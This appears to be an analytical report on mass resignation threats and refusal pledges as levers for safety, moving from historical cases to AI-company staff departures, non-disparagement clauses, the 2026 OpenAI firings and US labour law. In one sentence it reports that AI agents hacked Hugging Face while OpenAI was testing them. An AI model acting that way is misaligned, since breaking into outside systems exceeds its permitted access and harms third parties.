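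In February 2025, federal prosecutors resigned one after another over an order to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, had given the order to Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan. In an eight-page letter, Sassoon refused and indicated that she would resign if the order stood (Washington Examiner's *Manhattan US attorney and DOJ officials resign* (2025)). Bove accepted her resignation, accused her of insubordination and moved the case to Washington (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Order to Drop Adams Case Fuels Resignations in DC, NYC*). Two senior officials there quit when their superiors asked them to take it over, and by the end of the day six people had left. A judge dismissed the charges in April.

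If these prosecutors mainly wanted to avoid taking part in a decision they thought wrong, they succeeded. But they had little chance of preventing the dismissal, because the department needed only one lawyer willing to ask the court for it, and after each resignation Bove turned to the next person.

| Case | Who threatened to leave | Demand | Date | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish nurses, 2007 | 12,800 at first; about 22% of trained municipal care staff | 24% rise over 28 months | 19 November | No extra money; a law to order some back to work | 22–28% over four years |
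| Czech doctors, 2010–11 | 3,837; about 24% of state hospital doctors | Pay of 1.5–3 times the average wage | 1 March 2011 | Refusal, then an offer | CZK 2 billion for salaries |
| South Korean trainees, 2024–25 | About 10,000, from a group making up 40% of hospital staff | No increase in medical school places | None; they left within a day | Threats to suspend licences | Offer to freeze admissions after 13 months |
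| Justice Department, 2004 | Up to 30; most of the top leadership | A lawful basis for surveillance | 12 March, then postponed | Renewal without the department's approval, then talks | Bush changed the programme |
| Justice Department, 2021 | All assistant attorneys general, perhaps hundreds more | No promotion for Clark | The moment Trump appointed Clark | A three-hour meeting | Trump kept Rosen |
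| Adams case, 2025 | Six, one after another | Keep the charges | None | Bove moved the case to other prosecutors | A judge dismissed the charges |

### What separated success from failure?

The successful groups mostly asked for something the other side could easily grant. Trump only had to keep his acting attorney general. The Finnish and Czech employers could offer part of the money, which is probably why both disputes ended in compromise. Some safety demands at AI companies would also be easier to meet in part than others. Management could offer two months if staff asked for a six-month delay, but would have less room to compromise if they asked it to abandon a model.

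However, the demands in the South Korean and Adams cases were also narrow, and both decisions were formally easy to reverse. To reverse its decision, the South Korean government would have had to abandon its response to a doctor shortage and give in to people it had publicly threatened. A simple demand can therefore still be very hard to grant.

Setting a date helped because it gave both sides a reason to settle before anybody left. The Finnish deal came on the last evening. Both groups of health workers also had a notice period, when they had submitted their resignations but could still withdraw them. South Korea's trainees had no such period, so the government was negotiating with people who had already left. The 2004 case is an exception because Comey let his Friday deadline pass and still won. But he had made no public threat, so the delay did not embarrass him, and it gave the sick attorney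 general time to join him. A deadline can also help the other side by giving it time to act. Finland's government used the five weeks to pass a law against the nurses.

The Finnish nurses' and Czech doctors' threats worked with fewer than a quarter of staff taking part, far below the 97% who signed OpenAI's letter in 2023. The Finnish resignations were concentrated in the units that could least do without them. This suggests that organisers at an AI company should care at least as much about who signs as about how many sign. They should also consider how many people are needed to carry out the disputed decision. A chief executive needs only one willing manager to cancel a safety test, much as Bove needed one willing lawyer, but needs many more people to train a frontier model.

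The South Korean trainees were hard to replace, but they did not win quickly. Hospitals postponed procedures and relied on their remaining doctors, so the government could endure the shortage. When workers are hard to replace, governments may also be tempted to coerce them, as the Finnish law and the Korean licence threats show. A private company has no comparable power over people who quit.

Some decision-makers gave in because they expected to take the blame. Heger told a Czech newspaper that he would probably have to step down if six or seven thousand doctors gave notice (Pędziwol 2011, *Dziękujemy, odchodzimy*). He made his offer when fewer than 4,000 had done so. In Finland, a poll found that 61% of the public approved of the nurses' planned mass resignation, even though the prime minister accused them of threatening people's lives. In South Korea, doctors shared the blame, and patients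 protested against their walkout in July 2024.

Sassoon's letter gave critics of the Trump administration plenty of material, but Bove went ahead anyway. Blame seems to influence decision-makers only when they expect to suffer for it, which is hard for staff to judge in advance.

### The threats nobody remembers

Six cases are too few to test four factors properly, especially when the outcomes are already known. They also can't show how often threats succeed, because threats that fizzle out, like staff letters that stall, seldom become public.

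Even large resignation threats can be forgotten, and two later episodes are much less well known than the Finnish dispute of 2007. STTK's *Nurses’ unions say no to the conciliation committee pay deal proposal* (2022) reports that Tehy and another Finnish union began preparing a mass resignation again in May 2022. They later accepted pay rises averaging at least 17.3% over five years (Tehy). *Recent physician strike in Israel* describes how some Israeli doctors resigned in 2011 because they thought their association had sold them out in a pay deal.

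Successful threats can go unrecorded too. The public learned of the 2004 dispute only from later press reports and Comey's 2007 testimony. A manager who drops a plan because five engineers have threatened to leave has no reason to announce it, and the engineers may have agreed to keep quiet in return.

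## What came of scientists' pledges to refuse work?

In the mid-1980s, thousands of American scientists pledged not to work on missile defence, and most of them could keep that promise without leaving their jobs. People who sign a refusal pledge rule out a certain kind of future work but keep their posts and pay, so they often lose little at first. This makes signatures easier to collect than for a resignation threat, but it also makes the pledge less threatening to the other side.

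### The boycott of "Star Wars"

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a partly space-based shield that would destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Critics called it "Star Wars". In spring 1985, the programme's science office began recruiting university researchers. According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, the head of the office, James Ionson, said that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and make Congress more generous. Paul Gray, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that his university "will not be so used".

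That May, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, began a campaign against accepting SDI grants, Physics Today reported. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a petition at the University of Illinois, and the organisers later merged the two. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society, and hoped to turn the public and Congress against the programme. The pledge did not depend on a future event or a minimum number of signers, so it bound each person from the day they signed.

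The pledge to refuse work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars") spread quickly among physicists. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. By October, so had 42 of 56 physics faculty and senior researchers at Princeton (The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985)). The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, but that only a third of Harvard's physicists had signed. By May 1986, the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, including majorities in 59 physics departments (Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*). The signers made up 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

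The pledge went further than most physicists' opinions. Physics Today describes a survey of 549 physicists commissioned by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI. Respondents opposed deploying the system by 62% to 23%, but supported basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Universities were being asked to do basic research. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, gave a reason someone might still refuse, arguing that Congress would see every application for funding as a scientific endorsement of Reagan's plan.

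Some signers gave up very little, because nobody would have offered them an SDI grant. Ionson said that the vast majority worked in fields unrelated to the programme, though he had an interest in saying so. Princeton's organisers disagreed about how much refusal would hurt researchers. One of them, Elliott Lieb, expected it to hurt individuals, since other research money was getting tight. Signers also faced some risk of punishment. In July 1985, Donald Hicks, who was about to become a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he did not much want to fund people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research.

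### Did the programme run short of scientists?

In the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, a spokesman for the SDI office said it had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and had money for only 10% of them. On those figures, the office could have lost 2,700 proposals to the boycott and still spent all the money. Gronlund conceded that "lots of people" were still willing to take part. The boycott may have lowered the quality of the proposals, but nobody seems to have measured that.

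Engineers were more willing than physicists to take the money. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell who used SDI funds for his research on growing semiconductor crystals. For Shealy, the programme wasn't about shooting down missiles. Ionson told Charles it was "absolute garbage" to say that his programme existed partly to win support on campuses. Alex DeVolpi of Argonne National Laboratory, which had SDI projects, argued that missile defence and arms control research could benefit each other, and noted that the laboratory's funding for both had increased.

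Other scientists disliked SDI but objected to the boycott. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, argued that researchers should judge one another's work on its merits and not press colleagues to refuse a sponsor for political reasons. Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, replied that politics already influenced who got funding. Hicks's remark to the senators supports that reply to some extent. At Cornell, opponents of SDI considered asking the university to ban the research but dropped the idea. The vice-president for research thought they had realised that a ban would set a dangerous precedent.

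### Did Congress listen?

Kogut told The Christian Science Monitor that slowing the programme's growth would give Congress time to reassess it (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*). Congress did slow that growth. The table's budget figures come from Physics Today's *SDI*, and each fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | Approved by Congress | Cut |
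|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.00 billion | $1.62 billion | 19% |
| 1986 | $4.01 billion | $3.11 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $5.41 billion | $3.53 billion | 35% |

Congress made its first cut before the campaign started, so it was sceptical even without a boycott. The cuts deepened as the pledge spread, although the programme's budget still more than doubled in two years. In May 1986, when the organisers announced their 6,500 signatures, 49 senators complained in a letter that SDI's budget had grown faster than its technology had improved.

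Kogut claimed in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. It may have helped, since a senator with no training in physics could point to the country's best departments. But the senators had other reasons for doubt. A panel of computer scientists had concluded that nobody could write software reliable enough to run the system in its first battle, and the conservatives who wanted a missile defence were calling for a simpler one. The pledge probably made it easier to vote for cuts that many in Congress already wanted.

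### A boycott that ended with a promise

In February 2018, KAIST, a South Korean technology university, opened a centre for military AI research with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. Times Higher Education reported in *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* that Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had been asking KAIST about its plans since early March.

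He then organised a boycott, and more than 50 researchers signed his letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists in the field (Fortune (2018)). They pledged not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Most conditional pledges threaten a penalty if something happens, but this boycott began immediately and was to end when the university met the condition.

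KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, soon gave the assurance in almost the same words, as quoted by The Engineer. Walsh at first thought the university had left some questions unanswered. But after he consulted the other signers, they accepted KAIST's guarantees and called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*.

The signers got what they had asked for, but their demands were modest. KAIST did not have to close the centre, end its partnership with Hanwha or open the research to inspection. Walsh had heard that one project was an autonomous submarine, and IFLScience reported that he doubted whether anyone could keep meaningful control of one on an underwater mission. The boycott forced KAIST to make a public commitment that critics could later quote against it, but it is not known whether the boycott changed any weapon.

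### The autonomous weapons pledge

In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, announced a much broader pledge. The signers said they would not help develop, make, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, or "support" others in doing so (quoted in The Next Web, 2018). More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). The number of signatures later passed 5,200.

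Google DeepMind was the most prominent company to sign, and its three co-founders also signed as individuals. The pledge named no particular weapon or institution, set no date and assigned no one to monitor the signers. A company that makes no weapons could sign it without changing its work.

DeepMind's position has since become harder to judge. In 2025, its parent company dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made in 2018 after staff protested against a Pentagon project called Maven. Dropping that promise did not in itself break the separate pledge, which covers only weapons that kill without a human decision. There is no public evidence that DeepMind has built such a weapon.

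However, the signers also promised not to "support" such weapons. Suppose an army uses a DeepMind model to pick targets, and an officer has a few seconds to approve each one. DeepMind could say that a person made the decision, while a critic could say that the approval was a formality. If the work is classified, outsiders can't settle the argument. DeepMind's union organisers evidently did not think the 2018 signature was enough protection, because in 2026 they were asking for an individual right to refuse work that helps automate killing.

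### A pledge that included resigning

Technology workers published the Never Again pledge on 13 December 2016, the day before several of their chief executives met President-elect Donald Trump. During his campaign, Trump had raised the idea of registering Muslims. Leigh Honeywell, a security manager at the messaging company Slack, drafted the pledge with others, and it had about 60 signatures on the day of its release, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. *The neveragain.tech pledge* (Zestyping, 2016) put the total at over 2,800 later that month.

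The signers refused to build a database of people based on their religion or to help with mass deportations. They also promised to fight unethical uses of data inside their own companies and to resign if an employer tried to make them take part (ANCA's *Tech Leaders Cite Armenian Genocide in Pledge Rejecting Registries* (2016)). This was closer to a resignation threat than the other pledges, but each signer would have had to decide alone when to resign.

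Engadget's *Tech workers unite against a potential US Muslim registry* (2016) reported that Facebook and Twitter had both said they would not help build a Muslim registry. That was an easy commitment, since nobody had asked them to build one. The Christian Science Monitor's *True menace or 'straw man'* reported that people disagreed at the time about whether a registry was a real prospect.

Trump's first administration never set up the religious database, so that part of the pledge was never tested. It is less clear whether the part about deportations was tested. Immigration authorities use commercial databases and cloud services, but the pledge did not say how many deportations would count as "mass" or how directly a signer's work had to contribute. An engineer who maintained a general-purpose database could easily conclude that the promise did not apply to her. There is no well-known case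 of a signer resigning because of the pledge.

### The call not to create mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, which could then infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. They argued that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should refuse to fund attempts.

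This was a published recommendation, not a pledge for others to sign, but some researchers did change their plans. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. She and her co-authors thought the technology was at least a decade away, so the recommendation has not yet had its hardest test, when a laboratory is able to make a mirror cell.

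Mirror life was also unusually easy to give up, because no company was earning money from it and researchers could still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. If Adamala's salary had depended on finishing a mirror cell before a rival laboratory, stopping would have been much harder.

### What gave a pledge force?

A boycott hurts only if the signers control something the other side can't get elsewhere. The physicists had more control over prestige than over labour. Ionson's office had reportedly wanted that prestige, and a less distinguished applicant could not supply it. Similarly, any competent engineer could work on a submarine, but KAIST could not easily replace 50 leading researchers abroad as partners and hosts.

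The wording of a pledge also affected how easily colleagues could check whether a signer had kept it. They could find out fairly easily whether she had accepted a grant from the SDI office, because it was a named sponsor, but they would have much more trouble establishing whether she had "supported" an autonomous weapon. A pledge by AI researchers would be easier to check if it named a project or a customer instead of a kind of harm.

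Reputation mattered most when giving in was easy. KAIST depended on its international standing and could protect it with a statement. The SDI office answered to a president who strongly believed in the programme, so it could dismiss its critics as long as Congress kept paying.

The university scientists could choose their own funders, another advantage that staff at an AI company lack. People at government and industrial laboratories usually could not, and Physics Today noted that for some of them, taking the pledge "might be tantamount to promising to resign". Their organisers instead wrote an open letter that asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but did not commit signatories to refuse any work. More than 2,000 current and former laboratory staff had signed it by October 1986.

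## Why has concern about safety rarely led to coordinated exit?

OpenAI lost about half of its researchers on the long-term dangers of AI in 2024, but they left one at a time and made no joint demand. The figure is an estimate by one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at the company until that April. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 employees had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 were left. He said the departures had not been "a coordinated thing", just people "individually giving up". Fortune (2024) also put the loss at around half, possibly relying on his estimate.

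### Who left in 2024

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight departures by mid-May. William Saunders resigned in February, Ryan Lowe in March, and Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe in April. OpenAI reportedly fired two others, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The last two, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, led the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Sutskever was also the chief scientist and had voted to dismiss Sam Altman. OpenAI closed the team within days of their departure. John Schulman, a co-founder, had left by late August. Miles Brundage left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his AGI readiness team.

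Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of computing power. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. In June he helped organise a public letter about employees' freedom to warn of AI risks, but its signers did not threaten to resign.

The 14 people missing from Kokotajlo's count made up less than 2% of the 770 employees OpenAI had in late 2023, and all 30 safety researchers would have been about 4%. Apart from a few senior figures such as Sutskever and Schulman, they probably weren't essential to training models, at least in the short term. Even a well-organised threat from them might therefore have failed unless engineers from other teams joined it.

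### No obvious day to act

OpenAI's staff had a single event to react to in 2023, whereas the safety researchers' complaints built up over months. The nearest thing to a red line was OpenAI's promise, reported by NBC Los Angeles, to commit 20% of its computing power to the superalignment team over four years. After one year, nobody could prove that the company had broken that promise. Closing the team was a much clearer event, but by then both of its leaders had announced that they were leaving.

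Other possible triggers passed without a joint response. Fortune reported that staff had only nine days to test the safety of the GPT-4o model before its launch. A group that had agreed beforehand on a minimum testing period could have acted on this. Without an agreement, each employee had to decide alone whether nine days was bad enough to leave over.

### No shared employer, and shares to lose

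The people who left in 2024 went to different places. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* notes that Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, while Sutskever founded a start-up. Microsoft had promised in 2023 to hire everyone who left, but neither of these companies made a similar promise. A rival that recruits worried researchers one by one makes it easier for them to leave, but it doesn't give the rest a place they could threaten to go together.

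Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark were among several safety-minded people who left OpenAI in 2021, according to Transformer, and they went on to found Anthropic. So worried staff can leave together if they have somewhere to go. But their departure produced another frontier AI company, which makes it an awkward precedent for anyone who wants a walkout to slow the industry down.

The financial incentives also differed. Signing the letter in 2023 helped to protect a share sale, whereas anyone who resigned in 2024 gave up unvested shares. Kokotajlo said he had also given up equity to be free to criticise the company.

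The prospect of losing unvested shares probably explains why few people left better than it explains why those few didn't coordinate. Someone who is going to resign anyway will lose her unvested shares whatever her colleagues do. If she joined them in a threat first, she would lose little more than a few weeks, and perhaps risk the company dismissing her sooner.

### The people who might have started a protest

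Transformer reported that Kokotajlo, Leike, O'Keefe and Aschenbrenner appear not to have signed the 2023 letter, although Leike did call on the board to resign. Almost everyone around them signed, so these four were evidently willing to act differently from their colleagues. In the threshold model, such people can start a protest that others later join, but all four had left by mid-May 2024.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that he regretted not leaving sooner, because he had been considering it before the board crisis. Leaving may have been the right choice for him. But when the most worried employees leave one at a time, each has fewer allies at the company than the one before.

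OpenAI later hired more people with similar concerns. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, 13 times as many as the 30 safety researchers Kokotajlo remembered. The early departures may have prevented a protest in 2024, but they don't explain well why there was no resignation threat in 2026.

### Reasons to stay

Many worried researchers think they can do more good from inside. A commentary carried by NDTV in September 2026 gives three reasons why people who fear AI keep building it. Some expect benefits large enough to justify the risk. Others argue that nobody can learn to make dangerous systems safe without building and testing them. Still others believe rivals will go ahead anyway, so it's better for a responsible company to get there first.

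The last argument weakens a joint threat as well as a lone resignation. If all of OpenAI's researchers threatened to leave and won a six-month pause, Google and Anthropic could use those months to overtake OpenAI. The signers of the July letter seem to have had this in mind, since they asked the government for help instead of asking their own employers to stop.

Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after employees petitioned against it in 2018, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. The prospect of another company taking over the work mattered less to these employees because they could still keep Google out of it. A researcher trying to prevent a catastrophe gains little if a competitor causes it instead.

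The belief is also convenient for people with valuable shares. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on the majority and on "the incentives that the people are under". He was not surprised that AI companies concluded that their winning the race would be good for humanity.

Chief executives have made coordinated exit harder by publicly agreeing with their critics. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind endorsed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10% to 25%. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed pacing AI research. It makes little sense for employees to threaten to quit unless their chief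 executive adopts a view he has already expressed in public. They would have to demand something specific, such as a date by which he will stop a particular training run.

Google's military contracts have produced a clearer conflict because management defends them. DeepMind researchers Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch resigned over that work in 2026. Liguori had been part of the London office's union campaign, according to Steinhorn. Steinhorn also quotes a DeepMind employee who thinks Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted to their founder. If this outsider's impression is right, it would help explain why Anthropic has had no open revolt despite having so many worried researchers.

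### What leavers could not say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. The news site Vox revealed these terms (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision (Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Leaked documents cast doubt on the second claim by showing that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms (Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*). On 23 May, within a week of Vox's report, OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested equity and released former staff from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement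 provision was mutual" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024).

These terms let people resign but could keep them from saying why. If five people leave over the same safety problem and none of them may say so, their colleagues see five unrelated career moves. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI also told former staff it would not enforce non-solicitation terms. Such terms typically bar former employees from recruiting their old colleagues, so they could have obstructed a group departure more directly.

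The agreements can't be the main explanation. Schulman and Brundage made no joint demand when they left, even though OpenAI had already withdrawn the agreements. Ordinary confidentiality duties still applied, however. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the critics who published the June 2024 letter made few specific allegations because their agreements kept them from saying more.

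DeepMind had a similar clause in some British employment contracts. On 21 October 2026, Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Kirsch published the wording of his agreement the same day. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that her interview led colleagues to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and several posted an emoji referring to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause but thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

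On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google then announced that it had removed the lifelong restriction for new hires, but employees wanted it removed from existing contracts too (NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*). By 1 December, Google was looking into amending existing contracts as well, according to Steinhorn. Staff shared a grievance about the same contract wording, which Google could easily change. Liguori's resignation probably helped them more than a silent one would have.

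### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

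Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a later Journal report, describes how the three were fired. OpenAI suspected them of giving an outside safety researcher secret details of its model designs. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later, managers called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

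In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the three fired researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. They also said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, but did not say what it was. They insisted that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

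The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak said his managers objected to how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the company told her she had accessed an executive's email, and that she had asked it long before to remove that access. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. Other critics saw a pattern, since OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak that he also disputed. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but allowed that OpenAI might have good reasons it could not share.

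Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the alleged breach was. Even justified dismissals may discourage organising. An employee planning a joint letter would probably use private messages too, and she now knows the security team may ask to see her phone. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups.

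But fear can't explain why no resignation threat emerged before October. In September, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" to be allowed to say so (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*).

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the explanations with four cases. The 2026 letters include the July letter on pacing and one from March in which nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

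| | OpenAI, 2023 | Maven, 2018 | OpenAI departures, 2024 | Letters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What staff did | Threatened to quit together | Petitioned | Left separately | Signed letters |
| Single event or line | Altman's dismissal | One contract | None agreed | Clearer for military work than for pacing |
| Employer ready to take everyone | Microsoft | None | None | None |
| Effect on pay and shares | Success would protect a share sale | Little direct cost of signing | Leavers lost unvested shares | Little direct cost of signing |
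| Most concerned already gone | A few, in 2021 | No sign of it | Increasingly | Some, but others had joined |
| Would rivals defeat the purpose? | No | No | Probably | Yes for pacing, less so for military work |
| Clear opponent | The board | Management | Unclear | Management on military work, hardly anyone on pacing |
| Secrecy and fear | Little fear of the board | Some secrecy | Lifelong ban on criticism until May | DeepMind's clause; more fear at OpenAI after October |

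The Maven petition is evidence that staff can win a narrow concession without an offer from another large employer to hire them. It is weaker evidence about mass resignation, because it succeeded without one. Only the 2023 case combined a resignation threat by nearly all staff with an offer to hire them all, so such an offer may be necessary for a threat on that scale.

The October 2026 dismissals resembled Altman's in that OpenAI removed people abruptly, gave a vague reason and could have reversed the decision. In 2023, about 500 employees had signed a letter by the following Monday morning. In 2026, Wang urged staff to "take a stand", but thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented. This suggests that a clear event is not enough to produce coordinated action. The three researchers did not have Microsoft's backing, and no employee share sale depended on their reinstatement. Their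 colleagues may also have believed the company's account.

The cases can't show which of OpenAI's advantages in 2023 mattered most, because Microsoft's offer, the share sale and the signatures of senior executives were all present at once. None of the other cases had a comparable offer or share sale, and the July 2026 letter, which company leaders endorsed, contained no threat. The effects of competition and of sympathetic chief executives are just as hard to separate, since both were present in the 2026 campaign for pacing. It would help to see a case in which a wealthy employer offered to hire everyone who resigned over safety, or one in which a chief executive openly dismissed the danger.

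### Did most staff simply accept the risk?

Perhaps exit was rare because most employees thought the danger was tolerable. Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" at the time made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. If she was right, at least nine in ten did not sign even a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Many AI scientists have also thought the fears were exaggerated. In 2024, Goldman named Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who expected AGI to be decades away.

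The best explanation for the majority's behaviour is probably that most employees didn't share the concern. Some of those who didn't sign may have hidden their concern or never seen the letter, but with only 10% signing, many of the rest would have to be concerned to make a majority. People who find the risk intolerable are also less likely to take the job and more likely to leave it.

It explains less about the worried minority. At OpenAI, 394 signers could have done serious damage by leaving together, especially if they included people who ran the largest training projects. Some of them may have thought the industry was taking an unacceptable risk but still considered it acceptable to stay, because their employer would continue without them or its rivals would overtake it. A confidential survey could test this by asking employees whether they would want their company to pause alone, and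 whether they would want it to pause if other companies did too.

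## Does the law protect staff who threaten to quit or strike over safety?

Employees in the United States can lawfully resign together, but their company may be able to fire them first for threatening to do so. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason unless a statute forbids it. The most relevant statute is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, enforces. It protects joint protests about pay and working conditions. The law is unsettled on how far that protection extends to protests about what an AI model might do to the rest of the world.

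### Two people are enough

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects concerted activity, which means workers acting together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. According to OnLabor's *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness*, two employees acting together are enough, but they must also be acting for "mutual aid or protection".

In January 1959, seven workers at the Washington Aluminum Company went home because their machine shop was too cold, and the company fired them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that the firings were illegal, even though the workers had made no specific demand and had broken a rule against leaving without the foreman's permission.

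Technology staff have the same rights. According to the NLRB, an internet software company in Oakland, California, laid off employees soon after they raised group concerns about changes to their working conditions. The agency issued a complaint alleging that the layoffs were unlawful.

A company can still win if it proves that it would have fired the employees anyway. That would be hard to judge in the case of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, who dispute the company's reasons. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Section 7 can protect employees who take a shared workplace complaint to outsiders, but it does not protect leaking trade secrets.

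### Is AI safety a working condition?

In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), employees of a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a minimum wage increase. Their employer had no control over the veto, but the Supreme Court held that section 7 protected them because the issue affected them as employees. The Court added that the connection with employment can become too "attenuated" for protection, but did not say exactly when.

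A demand that the company refill five safety posts, or stop punishing staff who report alarming test results, is about jobs and discipline, while a demand to cancel a training run is mainly about the product. Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff start with recursive self-improvement, because it would automate their own jobs. According to the blog, a general catastrophe probably wouldn't count, since it would have to harm working conditions more than it harmed everything else. No court has ruled on that argument, but it is consistent with *Eastex*.

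The NLRB has sometimes interpreted "mutual aid" broadly. In *American Federation for Children* (2023), it protected an employee who had sought her coworkers' support for a former colleague hoping to be rehired. But members of the public whom a model might endanger have a much weaker connection to the workplace than a former colleague does.

Staff who publicly criticise their employer also risk being lawfully fired. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. Researchers who call their employer's model dangerous would be safer if they explained how the danger relates to their own workplace dispute.

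### Are team leads covered?

The National Labor Relations Act does not protect supervisors, so a company can generally fire one for joining a protest. Under Section 2(11), a supervisor is anyone who has even one of a list of powers, such as hiring, firing, promoting, disciplining or assigning work, and uses independent judgment in exercising it for the employer.

A job title does not determine whether someone is a supervisor. At LTV Electrosystems, the NLRB decided that "leadmen" were not supervisors, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision. An AI researcher who suggests experiments and reviews her colleagues' code may likewise be an ordinary employee, but she is probably a supervisor if her recommendations normally determine who gets promoted.

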